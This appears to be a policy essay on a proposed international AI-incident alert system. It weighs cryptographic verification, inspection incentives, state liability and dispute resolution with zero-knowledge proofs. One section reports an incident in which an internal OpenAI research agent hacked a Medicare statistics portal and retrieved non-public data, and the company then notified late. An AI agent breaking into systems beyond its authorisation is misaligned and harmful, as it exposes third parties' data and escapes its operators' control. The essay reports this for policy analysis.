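Cryptographic protocols can check that an authority has signed a state's data while keeping the data secret. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) propose a general method for adding such checks to protocols that split inputs into pieces. Their method is for protocols in which a majority of the parties are honest, so it allows for one cheat among three states but none between two.

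B might also worry that the signatures would leak its secrets. Under President Carter, the United States proposed moving 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, with a Russian sensor in each silo to sign a single bit, "missile" or "no missile". Anderson explains that some signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the sensor could have tried one number after another until ten bits in agreed positions in the signature spelled out a message. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand, which would have told the Russians where to aim. A scheme without a random component avoids this problem, but officials in B would still have reason to examine carefully any signing device that A had helped to build for B's data centres.

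### What could serve as the sensor for AI incidents?

For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent to a seismometer is probably the log that an AI company keeps of what its agents do. If a separate machine that the agents couldn't access signed each entry as it was made, they couldn't rewrite the log later without someone noticing. But the company decides what to record, and B's government could order it to record less.

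National reporting duties, which Paul Triolo saw as a first step for Washington and Beijing, would help with incidents that a government doesn't yet know about. A company in B would have to report a serious failure to a regulator, which would sign the report before it entered the joint system. But the signature would show only that the regulator received that report, and because the regulator belongs to B, B would be certifying its own evidence in a dispute about whether it lied. Simmons's design avoided this problem because neither side controlled the whole chain. Something similar might be possible here if the affected hospital or a foreign software supplier also signed the report, as long as B couldn't pressure them.

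Data centres could provide signed records too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent ways to check whether states follow rules on AI:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
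- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues conclude that these methods could eventually give states confidence in one another's compliance, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested. They were also considering activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. An agent that breaks into a hospital network might need very few chips, and a power meter would be unlikely to detect it. For incidents, whistleblowers and intelligence services may be more useful than the hardware. They are available now and can sometimes reveal what a state left out or never knew, though Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear.

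Even with good records, B would want to remove patients' names and details of security holes before anyone else saw them. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes an American device, the Red Box, that lets a host review and redact sensor data while the monitor remains confident that the data is authentic. This might suit AI logs, but B could redact the lines that make the difference between a 6 and an 8.

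### Was it a 6 or an 8?

Suppose the signed logs show that four hospitals in B lost the use of their computers for 30 hours. One analyst scores this an 8 because ambulances had to take patients elsewhere. Another scores it a 6 because the backups worked and nobody died. Both have read the same authentic records, and either could be sincere. But if A enters a 7 and C enters a 1, the first analyst's score causes an alert and the second's doesn't.

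According to Brotz, verification consists of an agreement, a series of measurements, an analysis of the results and a judgement. A seismometer signs a measurement, but a severity score comes from the analysis and the judgement. A signature on the score therefore proves only who gave it and that nobody has changed it since. If B knowingly entered a false score and inspectors later produced the logs, B could still attribute the score to its analysts' caution.

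The states could instead agree on a formula and let the program calculate the score from signed facts, such as the number of hospitals and the length of the outage. B would then have much less freedom to skew the score. Establishing the facts would still take some judgement, for example about whether an AI agent caused the outage or a technician made a mistake while following its advice. A formula written in advance would also eventually fit some incident badly, and the fault would then lie in the rule rather than the input.

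### Checks at the point of entry

A false score of 6 passes any range check, but a consistency check may catch it. For example, a rule might require a score of at least 7 for any hospital outage longer than 24 hours. If B entered 30 hours and a score of 6, the program would refuse the entry.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes how such checks can run inside protected hardware, after the inputs go in and before any result comes out. The run then continues or stops. The design also prevents a participant from giving different inputs to different machines. When a participant must use data approved in advance, the hardware calculates the fingerprint from the bytes it receives, because a fingerprint that the participant declares might belong to different data. The outcome of the checks isn't secret, so the other participants would learn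 something about the data if the run stopped.

B can get around the consistency check by entering 20 hours as well as the 6. B would then have to maintain a more elaborate false story, perhaps with more people's help, but the check can't detect that the story is false. Such checks are probably more useful for catching honest mistakes than lies.

A wage study in Boston gives some idea of what happens in practice when such slips occur. Since 2015 the Boston Women's Workforce Council has used secure multiparty computation to combine payroll figures from local employers. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, report that the third parties approached as possible custodians feared lawsuits. Each employer therefore added a random number to each of its payroll totals. It sent the masked totals to a server at Boston University, along with the random numbers, which were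 encrypted so that only the Council could read them. The university added up the masked totals, the Council added up the random numbers, and subtracting the second sum from the first gave the combined payroll. Neither could see any single employer's figures unless they colluded.

Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, acknowledge that the Council had to trust employers to submit valid data. A single bad entry would make the total useless. For instance, an employer that entered cents instead of dollars would appear to have a payroll 100 times its real size. The web page therefore warned users about suspicious figures before they submitted them, and employers could resubmit as often as they liked until the session closed, typically after two weeks. After that, errors were much harder to detect because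 nobody could inspect the individual entries.

The study grew from about 40 employers in 2015 to 114 in 2017, which together had 166,705 employees. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, companies can now use the technology to comply with a state reporting law.

In a related project in 2018, nine companies used an adapted version of the software to report how much they spent with minority-owned businesses. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues recount in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that one participant ran into an error because a figure exceeded the system's maximum of 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. During the session, the team rebuilt all the hidden pieces with a limit of about 1.1 trillion, without revealing anyone's figures. The team learned only that the participant's figure was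 above the old limit, which was already apparent from public earnings reports.

This repair was possible because the bad entry produced an error. A plausible wrong figure would have been added to the total unnoticed, and Lapets and colleagues say that recovery from incorrect submissions is often impossible. The Boston projects are good evidence that honest mistakes happen and that catching them early is useful. They are weaker evidence about lies, since a single employer has little to gain from distorting a citywide total, while B can suppress an alert with two points.

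### Checks against the outside world

Catching a plausible false number requires comparing it with other evidence. Analysts do this routinely for the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how stations protect their data with locked vaults and intrusion switches, while analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with those from the rest of the network. A large explosion registers at many stations, so a falsified reading from one of them would stand out.

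AI incidents that cross borders may also leave traces in several countries. In the joint alert system, A could therefore enter a second number each week, its own estimate of the worst incident in B. The program would compare this with B's score and raise a flag if the two differed by more than a permitted gap. Suppose A estimates 8 and B falsely enters 6. With a permitted gap of one point, the program would flag the difference, but it would also raise a flag whenever honest analysts disagreed by two points. With a gap of three, it would avoid many of those false alarms but miss B's lie. B could also learn from a flag how closely A has been watching, and A might invent an estimate to embarrass B. Still, this is one of the few checks that could help when B doesn't know about its own incident.

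The states could also inspect records at random. Every week, B would commit to its score and to the files behind it. At the end of the year, the states would draw some weeks by lot, and B would have to open the files for those weeks, or perhaps prove something about them without opening them. If B lied in one week out of 52 and the inspectors checked ten, they would have a 19% chance (10/52) of checking that week. If B lied in three weeks, they would have about a 48% chance of checking at least one of them. The missile negotiations offer a precedent. The shuffling scheme was never built, and Anderson recounts that a later treaty relied on sampling, in which the Russians could name 20 silos and have them uncapped for their satellites to see.

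The commitments prevent B from rewriting its files after the draw. But if B never recorded an incident, the inspectors would find consistent files with no sign of it. They would have to visit the hospitals to discover the omission.

### When does a lie stop paying?

Suppose B gains G from a lie that goes undetected, perhaps by avoiding embarrassment. If the others detect it, B loses L instead, and this happens with probability p. On average, the lie brings B

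(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative when p > G/(G + L), which means the state expects to lose by lying. If L is four times G, the threshold is 1/5, so the other states need more than a 20% chance of detecting the lie.

| Loss if caught | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| The same as the gain | 50% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 49 times the gain | 2% |

With L = 4G, inspectors would need to check 11 weeks a year (11/52, or about 21%) to deter B from a single lie, as ten wouldn't quite be enough. This assumes that they always recognise a lie when they open the right file. If B can pass off half of its false scores as differences of opinion, inspectors would need to check 21 weeks to get the same effect.

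The formula also assumes that B loses its gain when the others catch it. If B used the lie to protect its own networks two days before anyone else, it keeps that advantage even if it is caught. The lie then brings G − pL on average, so p has to exceed G/L, or 25% in the example, for B to lose on average. If L is no larger than G, even certain detection doesn't make the lie a net loss.

Treating B as a single person creates another problem. The minister who changes the score benefits now, while the penalty may fall on the country after the minister has left office. For that minister, L could be close to zero unless B's own courts or parliament pursue the matter.

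It isn't obvious how the other states would impose a large L on a powerful one. If they excluded it, they would lose its data, and the most powerful states probably have the most valuable data. They could ask every state to deposit money in advance, but a sum that seems large to a small country would mean little to the United States or China. They could withhold alerts from the offender for a few months, which hurts more if the alerts are useful, but an incident might then spread through the offender's networks and back into theirs. Or they could link honesty to something else the offender wants, such as trade, if the negotiators were willing to mix the two. The American proposal of September 2026 left out chip export controls.

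For a powerful state, it may be easier to raise the chance of detection (p) than the loss it faces if caught (L). Governments can agree on an inspection schedule before any dispute arises, but they would have to impose a penalty during one. A powerful state could still turn the inspectors away, but everyone would see the refusal.

Heavy penalties also give B a reason not to learn about its own incidents if an honest mistake is punished as heavily as a lie. B could be lenient with companies that fail to report, and then enter a 0 without knowingly lying. The states could weaken this incentive by waiving most of the penalty when a government corrects its own score within two weeks, much as the Boston employers could resubmit their figures. But a government that lied would also have two weeks to find out whether anyone had noticed.

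## Who answers in law for a false or missed alert?

The failures in A's hospitals cost $30 million. A's government believes an alert two days earlier would have prevented them, and it wants somebody to pay. No court has decided a case about a joint alert and no treaty covers one, so A's lawyers would have to work from general rules and old cases.

### What A would have to prove against B

The general rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted over several decades. A state is responsible for an action or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Courts cite the articles and treat many of them as statements of customary law, although they are not a treaty. In the resolution attached to the UN General Assembly's *Draft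 Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the Assembly only took note of the articles and left open whether governments would ever adopt them.

Attribution is the easy part. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, which covers B's analyst and minister. Under Article 7, the analyst's conduct still counts as B's even if the analyst ignored instructions.

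Breach is harder to establish, because the articles don't contain a duty to enter a correct score. That duty would have to come from the treaty that set up the system, so whether a wrong score is a breach depends largely on the treaty's wording.

| B's duty under the treaty | What A has to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| To enter a correct score | B's entry was too low | Partly in A's and C's own scores |
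| To take reasonable care | Also that B's analyst worked carelessly | In B's files |
| Not to deceive | Also that B knew the score was wrong | In B's files, or only in a minister's memory |

Under the first wording, A can build much of its case without seeing B's data. If A and C open their commitments before a tribunal, everyone can see that they entered 7 and 1. The system reported "no alert", so the total was at most 14, and B must have entered 6 or less. If B had entered 7, the total would have been 15, so A only has to show that no reasonable analyst would have scored below 7 when four hospitals lost their computers for 30 hours. It doesn't have to prove that the right score was 8. But A and C have to reveal their own scores, and C, which suffered no loss, may not want to.

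A would still have to prove causation, because Article 31 requires a responsible state to repair only the injury its wrongful act caused. B will argue that A's officials would have done nothing even with two days' notice.

### Corfu: knowledge proved from the shore

Even without a treaty, A could argue that B knew of a danger and failed to warn. In the leading case, *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible for mine explosions that it may have had no part in planning.

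On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north between Corfu and the Albanian coast, through a channel that the Royal Navy had already swept for mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and the *Volage* hit another while towing her. By the British count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there, from a recently laid field.

Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain then argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto the ships a few days before the explosions. The Court found this testimony insufficient because a charge of "such exceptional gravity against a State" required more certainty.

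Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges held that control over territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But such control often prevents the victim from getting direct evidence, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

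Two sets of facts persuaded the judges that Albania knew about the minelaying. First, Albania had watched the channel closely, and its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Second, the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The Court's experts went to Albania and tested whether a lookout would have noticed them by sending out a small, unlit ship on a moonless night. From the lookout post, they heard its motor at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570 metres.

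Having found that Albania knew about the mines, the Court held that it had a duty to warn approaching ships. Albania's coastguards had reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, in time to warn them. The Court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, records a vote of 11 to 5 against Albania. In December 1949 the Court set compensation at £843,947. Albania and Britain didn't settle the matter until the 1990s.

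*Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note on the judgment, suggests that the looser standard of evidence shifted the burden of proof in practice, although the judges wrote that it did not. That would help A, since B controls its data centres as exclusively as Albania controlled its coast. A would also be wise to allege only that B knew, as Britain finally did with Albania, because a charge that B's minister falsified the score would require stronger proof.

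The analogy is weaker on evidence. Anyone can look at the sea from a cliff, but A's experts can't observe B's hospital networks from outside. If B let them in, as Albania did, they could replay the agent's attack on a copy of B's monitoring system and see whether it raised an alarm. The duty also covers only dangers that a state knows about. Many lawyers apply it to cyber operations too, though some governments doubt that it binds them there.

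### The state that acted, and the participants together

In another week, A enters 5 and C enters 2 for minor incidents, while B enters 9 for a glitch that turns out to be harmless. The total is 16, so the alert goes out. A's government thinks servers in C are spreading an attack, breaks into them and shuts them down.

C's claim against A doesn't depend on any hidden input, because the damaged servers are in C. The hidden inputs weaken A's defence. A could plead necessity under Article 25 only if its act was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under the Commission's commentary, the peril must also be objectively established, but A has only the word "alert". A human custodian could have told A how strong the evidence was. A might recover some of the cost from B, but it would have to answer to C first.

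C couldn't hold all the participants responsible merely because they took part. Under Article 47, an injured state can pursue each of several states responsible for the same wrongful act, without recovering more than its total loss, but running an agreed program correctly isn't a wrongful act. It would be different if A, B and C had promised to warn a fourth state, D, and then chose a threshold they knew would miss dangers to it. D could prove that from the published rule alone, and it could choose which of the three to sue. In 1989, for example, Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on land that Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered together. The Court let the case proceed, and Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million.

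The Court limited this in 1954, in a dispute over Albanian gold that Britain wanted to put towards the Corfu award. It refused to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, because Albania had not consented to the case. So D couldn't sue A if the whole claim depended on whether B had lied, unless B agreed to appear.

A would also usually need B's consent to take it to court. The International Court of Justice hears only states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. A's own courts would usually have to dismiss a suit against B because of state immunity. If a joint alert treaty had no clause on jurisdiction, A would therefore have no court to hear its claim, even if the claim was good.

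### The operator, the programmers and the hardware maker

If the states set up an organisation with its own legal personality to run the system, the Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) apply much the same test to it. A would have to show that the organisation's staff broke one of its obligations, for example by running an old version of the program. Hidden inputs hardly make this harder to prove, because the operator's duties concern how the system runs, and the technical checks on that are good. If the states instead run the protocol on their own servers, there may be no organisation to hold responsible.

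The bigger obstacle is immunity. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed almost 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims in 2013, and a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit in 2016 because the UN was immune. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that December, but the victims never got a hearing on who was at fault. The treaty for a joint alert system would need to waive the operator's immunity or create a tribunal for claims against it, because neither exists by default.

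Programmers don't usually have immunity unless they work for a government or an international organisation. If the program compared the sum with 51 instead of 15, A could find the mistake by reading the code. A would then need to prove that the programmers owed it a duty under a contract or national law, and that the mistake changed that week's result. Proving the second point requires the states to rerun the committed scores. Software contracts commonly cap damages at an amount tied to the price. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate only individuals, so a similar rule might help a patient in one of A's hospitals but not A's government.

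A claim against the hardware maker faces the same legal hurdles and is harder to prove. A forged attestation can pass every check, so A may be unable to show that the seal failed. The maker is probably the hardest of the candidates for A to hold liable.

### The AI company: OpenAI and the Medicare portal

That leaves the company whose agent caused the incident. Under Articles 8 and 11, a private company's acts count as B's only if B directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. The breach of an Australian government portal in 2026 is the best example so far of how a company answers for an incident.

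Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident in a review of billions of agent runs.
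- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials or patient records. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because most of the evidence is OpenAI's.

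Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to come. Kwon apologised and called the response "not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also told the committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. OpenAI now notifies the affected party even when it has only partial information, and it reported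 a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

The hearing worked rather well in Bovens's terms, since it had a forum, an actor who had to explain himself, and follow-up questions. There was less sign of legal consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that notification was at their own discretion.

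On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for slow notification, and a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by one's AI model. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government only to "consider" a mandatory scheme. Legislation is due in 2027. The government has withheld the full review, a decision the prime minister linked to national security.

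A joint alert between the United States and Australia probably wouldn't have helped before 10 September. Unless OpenAI had told the US government, the American analyst would have entered 0 in good faith. The United States would then have breached a duty to enter a correct score but not a duty of honesty, and it would have breached a duty of care only if it should have required companies to report. A treaty that holds states responsible for their entries therefore also has to require them to collect the information.

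### Liability without fault

Most of A's difficulties come from having to prove that somebody was at fault. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim needs to show only whose object it was and what it damaged. In orbit, where both sides have chosen to take the risk, a state pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault.

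In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability, and Canada never had to find out why the satellite had failed.

If B were strictly liable for harm from AI incidents that start on its territory, A could ignore the 6 altogether. A would still have to prove that the agent came from B and that the damage was $30 million, but neither is a hidden input. This is a big advantage, but an agent can be harder to trace to one state than debris with a Soviet reactor in it. The agent might use a model from one country, run on servers in another and act for a customer in a third. The convention handles shared launches by making every launching state liable for the whole sum, and few governments would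 accept that liability for every program that runs on their soil.

Strict liability for the alert itself makes less sense. If a system raised about ten false alerts a year without any misconduct, each would produce a claim, and a state could most easily avoid these claims by entering low scores.

### Who answered when public warnings failed

At 3:34 in the morning on 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Chile, causing a tsunami that killed more than 150 people. Within about 12 minutes of the earthquake, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued a warning that covered the Chilean coast. Chile's navy sent the national emergency office its own alert, which the office found unclear, and then cancelled it before five o'clock. Officials told the public that there was no danger of a tsunami while waves were already hitting parts of the coast.

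The navy removed the head of its oceanographic service within days, and the director of the emergency office resigned in March. Prosecutors later charged several officials with negligent homicide. In 2016 a court in Santiago suspended proceedings against six of them in return for payments to victims' families, so nobody was convicted. Some families also won compensation from the state in civil suits.

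Hawaii had the opposite failure. At 8:07 on 13 January 2018, phones across the state showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill." The state took 38 minutes to send a correction. It first said that an employee had pressed the wrong button, but the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, found that the officer who sent the alert believed the attack was real. A supervisor had run an unannounced drill during a change of shift, and the recorded message contained both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". One person could send an alert without anyone else's approval, and the state's emergency management agency had no plan for withdrawing a false one. The agency dismissed the officer, its administrator resigned, and the state began to require two people to send an alert.

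In both cases investigators could find out who had known what and when. The Hawaiian inquiry also explained the false alert by looking at the drill and the software, which was more useful than the convenient explanation that one employee had been clumsy. An inquiry into the missed alert among A, B and C would find that each of the three groups of officials had seen only one number.

All of this happened inside one country, whose courts and regulators had power over the people involved. There are fewer precedents between states. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, and no government brought a legal claim against it.

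### Is there a responsibility gap?

It may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some wrong alerts. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this is so for some of the harm done by machines that learn. He reasoned that we hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because they know how the machine behaves and can control it. But a machine that changes its own behaviour through experience may do something that neither could have predicted or prevented. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

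The usual reply is that people who choose to use a system can take responsibility for its results even if they can't predict each one. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that any gap in responsibility would result from human decisions about how to assign it, not from the complexity of the technology. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

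Matthias's argument doesn't fit the running example well. With three scores from 0 to 10, there are only 11³ = 1,331 possible combinations of inputs, and anyone could list the result for each. The states have full control over the rule and can predict everything it does, but they don't know who entered what. If they replaced the sum with a neural network that took raw incident logs as input, they still wouldn't know who entered what, and they would also lose full control over the rule and the ability to predict its results.

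The reply works well for the false alert. A chose to join, chose to believe the alert and chose to break into C's servers, so it is reasonable for A to answer to C. It works less well for the missed alert, where A received no warning and did nothing. Arguably A should still bear the consequences, because it adopted the system and relied on the absence of an alert, and a government that dismissed its own analysts because it had a joint system might deserve that. But if B's minister changed an 8 to a 6, the minister is clearly responsible for the missed alert, yet the principle puts the loss on A, which was deceived and can't prove it.

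### What a treaty could settle in advance

The negotiators could make alerts purely advisory, so that each government decides on its own response and answers for it. Tsunami warnings already work this way. The Pacific centre's bulletins in 2010 were advice to governments, which is one reason the consequences fell on Chilean officials. In a related proposal about verification tools, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An advisory rule prevents an alert from triggering anything automatically and settles most disputes about false alerts, but it doesn't help A when no alert arrives.

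Each state could also name an official who signs every entry. The official would answer for it at home, and a minister who wanted a 6 would have to find someone willing to sign it. In Chile and Hawaii, named people lost their jobs quickly. But officials might protect themselves by scoring high, because a missed alert would probably hurt their careers more than a false one. If the honest scores are 5, 4 and 3, the sum is 12, and one extra point from each official would raise it to 15 and trigger an alert.

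A compensation fund would pay A without deciding who was at fault. If the three states share the $30 million loss equally, each bears $10 million, including A. B would expect to pay less than that if A had to prove its case to get anything and had less than a one-in-three chance of winning. With a one-in-five chance, for example, B's expected bill would be $6 million. A's chance may well be that low when the inputs are hidden. C would pay for something it had no part in, so it would need a good reason to sign. The international fund for oil spills has a comparable structure. Companies that receive oil by sea finance it, and it pays victims when the shipowner's liability doesn't cover the damage.

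Finally, the treaty could waive claims over entries that a state made in good faith. The American aviation regulator waives penalties for most inadvertent violations if the pilot reports them within ten days to a system run by NASA. The planned Australian rules may also give some protection to companies that report on time, according to HeadTopics. Like a grace period for corrections, a waiver encourages states to admit mistakes. But A would have to prove bad faith, which is very hard to do from outside. The negotiators could instead make B prove its good faith before it gets the waiver, since B has the files.

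These provisions work better together. The fund could pay A at once, without a trial, and then recover the $30 million from B unless B showed that its analyst had scored the outage honestly. C would get its contribution back if B couldn't justify the score, and B would have to choose between paying and disclosing some of its records.

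## How can a state contest a finding without showing its data?

B may be able to justify its score with a zero-knowledge proof, without handing its records to anyone. Whether that helps depends on what the states disagree about. After the missed alert, any of them could lodge a challenge, a formal claim that an alert, or the absence of one, was wrong. A challenge could rest on four different complaints.

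| What the challenger claims | Who holds the evidence | Is a proof possible without showing data? |
|---|---|---|
| The result doesn't follow from the entries | Everyone, in the public transcript | Yes |
| The challenger's own entry was mistaken | The challenger | Yes, if it committed to the underlying records beforehand |
| Another state's entry was false | Mostly the accused state | The accused can prove that its entry matches its records, but not that the records match events |
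| The agreed rule doesn't suit the case | Everyone, because the rule is public | No, because it is a matter of judgement |

If the protocol is publicly auditable, anyone can settle a complaint about the result by checking the proof again, which takes milliseconds. The states could still argue about which program they had approved. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this mattered. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to produce evidence for criminal trials. The regulator approved the program without defining exactly what it was approving, so unnamed employees apparently decided for themselves which later changes needed a new approval. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that for such a program, a regulator could sign a precise description, and each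 result could come with a proof that the signed program produced it. If A, B and C did this, the document all three had signed would settle an argument about whether the threshold was 15 or 51.

A state can contest the rule itself without revealing its data. If A scores a catastrophe 10 and no alert follows, A can use hypothetical scores to argue that a single 10 should be enough. B and C may sincerely prefer a rule under which no single state can trigger an alert, and no proof can show that they are wrong.

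Complaints about mistaken or false entries are harder, because the evidence is secret and somebody still has to decide whom to believe.

### What an outsider needs in order to decide

Elections have a similar problem. Only the voter knows how they voted, so if a voter complains that the authority recorded the wrong ballot, nobody else can tell whether the voter is a victim or a liar. Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2020), in *Dispute Resolution in Voting*, consider a dispute resolvable if any third party can unambiguously determine who is right. They require a voting protocol to guarantee that:

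- a voter whose ballot is missing from the public list can convince others that the authority is at fault
- a voter who finds a ballot recorded in their name that they never cast can do the same
- by the end of the election, every voter who cast a ballot either finds it correctly recorded or has evidence against the authority
- nobody can make an honest authority look guilty.

The last guarantee matters as much as the others, because without it any group of sore losers could discredit an election by lying.

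Basin and colleagues also require that the verdict depend only on public information, evidence that somebody has collected for the dispute, and messages that others could observe. In the joint alert, entries take the place of ballots, and whoever runs the bulletin board takes the place of the voting authority. If B claims that it sent a correction on Tuesday but the board has no trace of it, B needs a signed receipt or a witness to support its claim.

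But the operator could take the correction and withhold the receipt. An outsider then couldn't tell whether B was denied a receipt or never sent anything. Basin and colleagues show that a protocol can guarantee timely evidence only under strong assumptions, for example that the network never loses certain messages or that the authority always confirms what it receives. They also decide in advance that the authority is responsible if a message that should be on the board is missing, since its job was to provide a working connection. The protocol of Ishai and colleagues instead records the silent party as the culprit. Either convention is unfair to someone if a third party cuts the connection, but a treaty needs to choose one before a dispute arises.

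*The DROP Protocol* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2025) relies instead on observers for in-person voting. Officials from A and C could likewise sit in the room where B submits its sealed entry. They would see that B submitted something, and when, but not the number. This brings people back into the system, though they would have much less power than a custodian and B would have much less to fear from them.

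Such a scheme is easy to design badly. *Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution in the Improved Bingo Voting* (2020) analyzes one voting scheme, mostly with automated tools. The scheme could resolve disputes if the voting authority was honest, but disputes are often about whether the authority was honest.

The comparison with elections fails in two ways. Basin and colleagues treat everyone who runs the election as a single authority, and they require only that outsiders can tell that some part of it misbehaved. That is enough to annul an election, but if A, B and C run the alert system together, a verdict against "the authority" applies to all three and doesn't show which one misbehaved.

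The other, more serious difference is that a vote can't be false, because it only expresses what the voter wants. An election dispute is therefore about whether the authority recorded what the voter sent. B's 6 reached the board exactly as B sent it, so by the standards of an election nothing went wrong.

### How B proves that its records yield 8

Suppose the agreed scoring rule gives one point for each hospital that lost its computers (up to five), one for every full ten hours of outage (up to four), and one if ambulances were diverted. B's records for the week show four hospitals, 30 hours and diverted ambulances, so the score should be 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. B's analyst misread the log as 10 hours and got 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. B discovers the mistake a few days later and wants to correct it without showing anyone the log.

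1. **Entry.** When B submitted its score, it published a commitment to the 6 and another to the week's incident records. It can't change either of them now.
2. **Challenge.** B posts a signed notice on the bulletin board that names the week and claims that its own entry was mistaken. The operator signs a receipt.
3. **Proof.** B publishes a commitment to a corrected score. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed rule, applied to the records from the first step, gives the number in this new commitment.
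4. **Re-run.** The states repeat the hidden computation with the original entries from A and C and the new one from B. The sum is now 7 + 8 + 1 = 16, and the result is "alert".
5. **Outcome.** The board keeps the old result, the proof and the new result side by side, with a note that a mistaken entry by B caused a missed alert.

The alert comes too late to protect A's hospitals, but it establishes the cause of the miss, which a compensation fund would need to know.

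A simplified version of the proof in the third step needs only school arithmetic. Bamberger and colleagues compare the proof to putting each piece of data in a locked box. The others can merge the boxes according to the agreed rule without opening them, and B then supplies a key that opens only the merged box. Their paper sketches a scheme by Torben Pedersen that works this way for addition. To commit to a number *m*, B picks a random number *r*, multiplies 2 to the power *m* by 3 to the power *r*, divides by 23, and publishes the remainder.

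| Points for | *m* | *r* | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Hours | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ambulances | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 9 |

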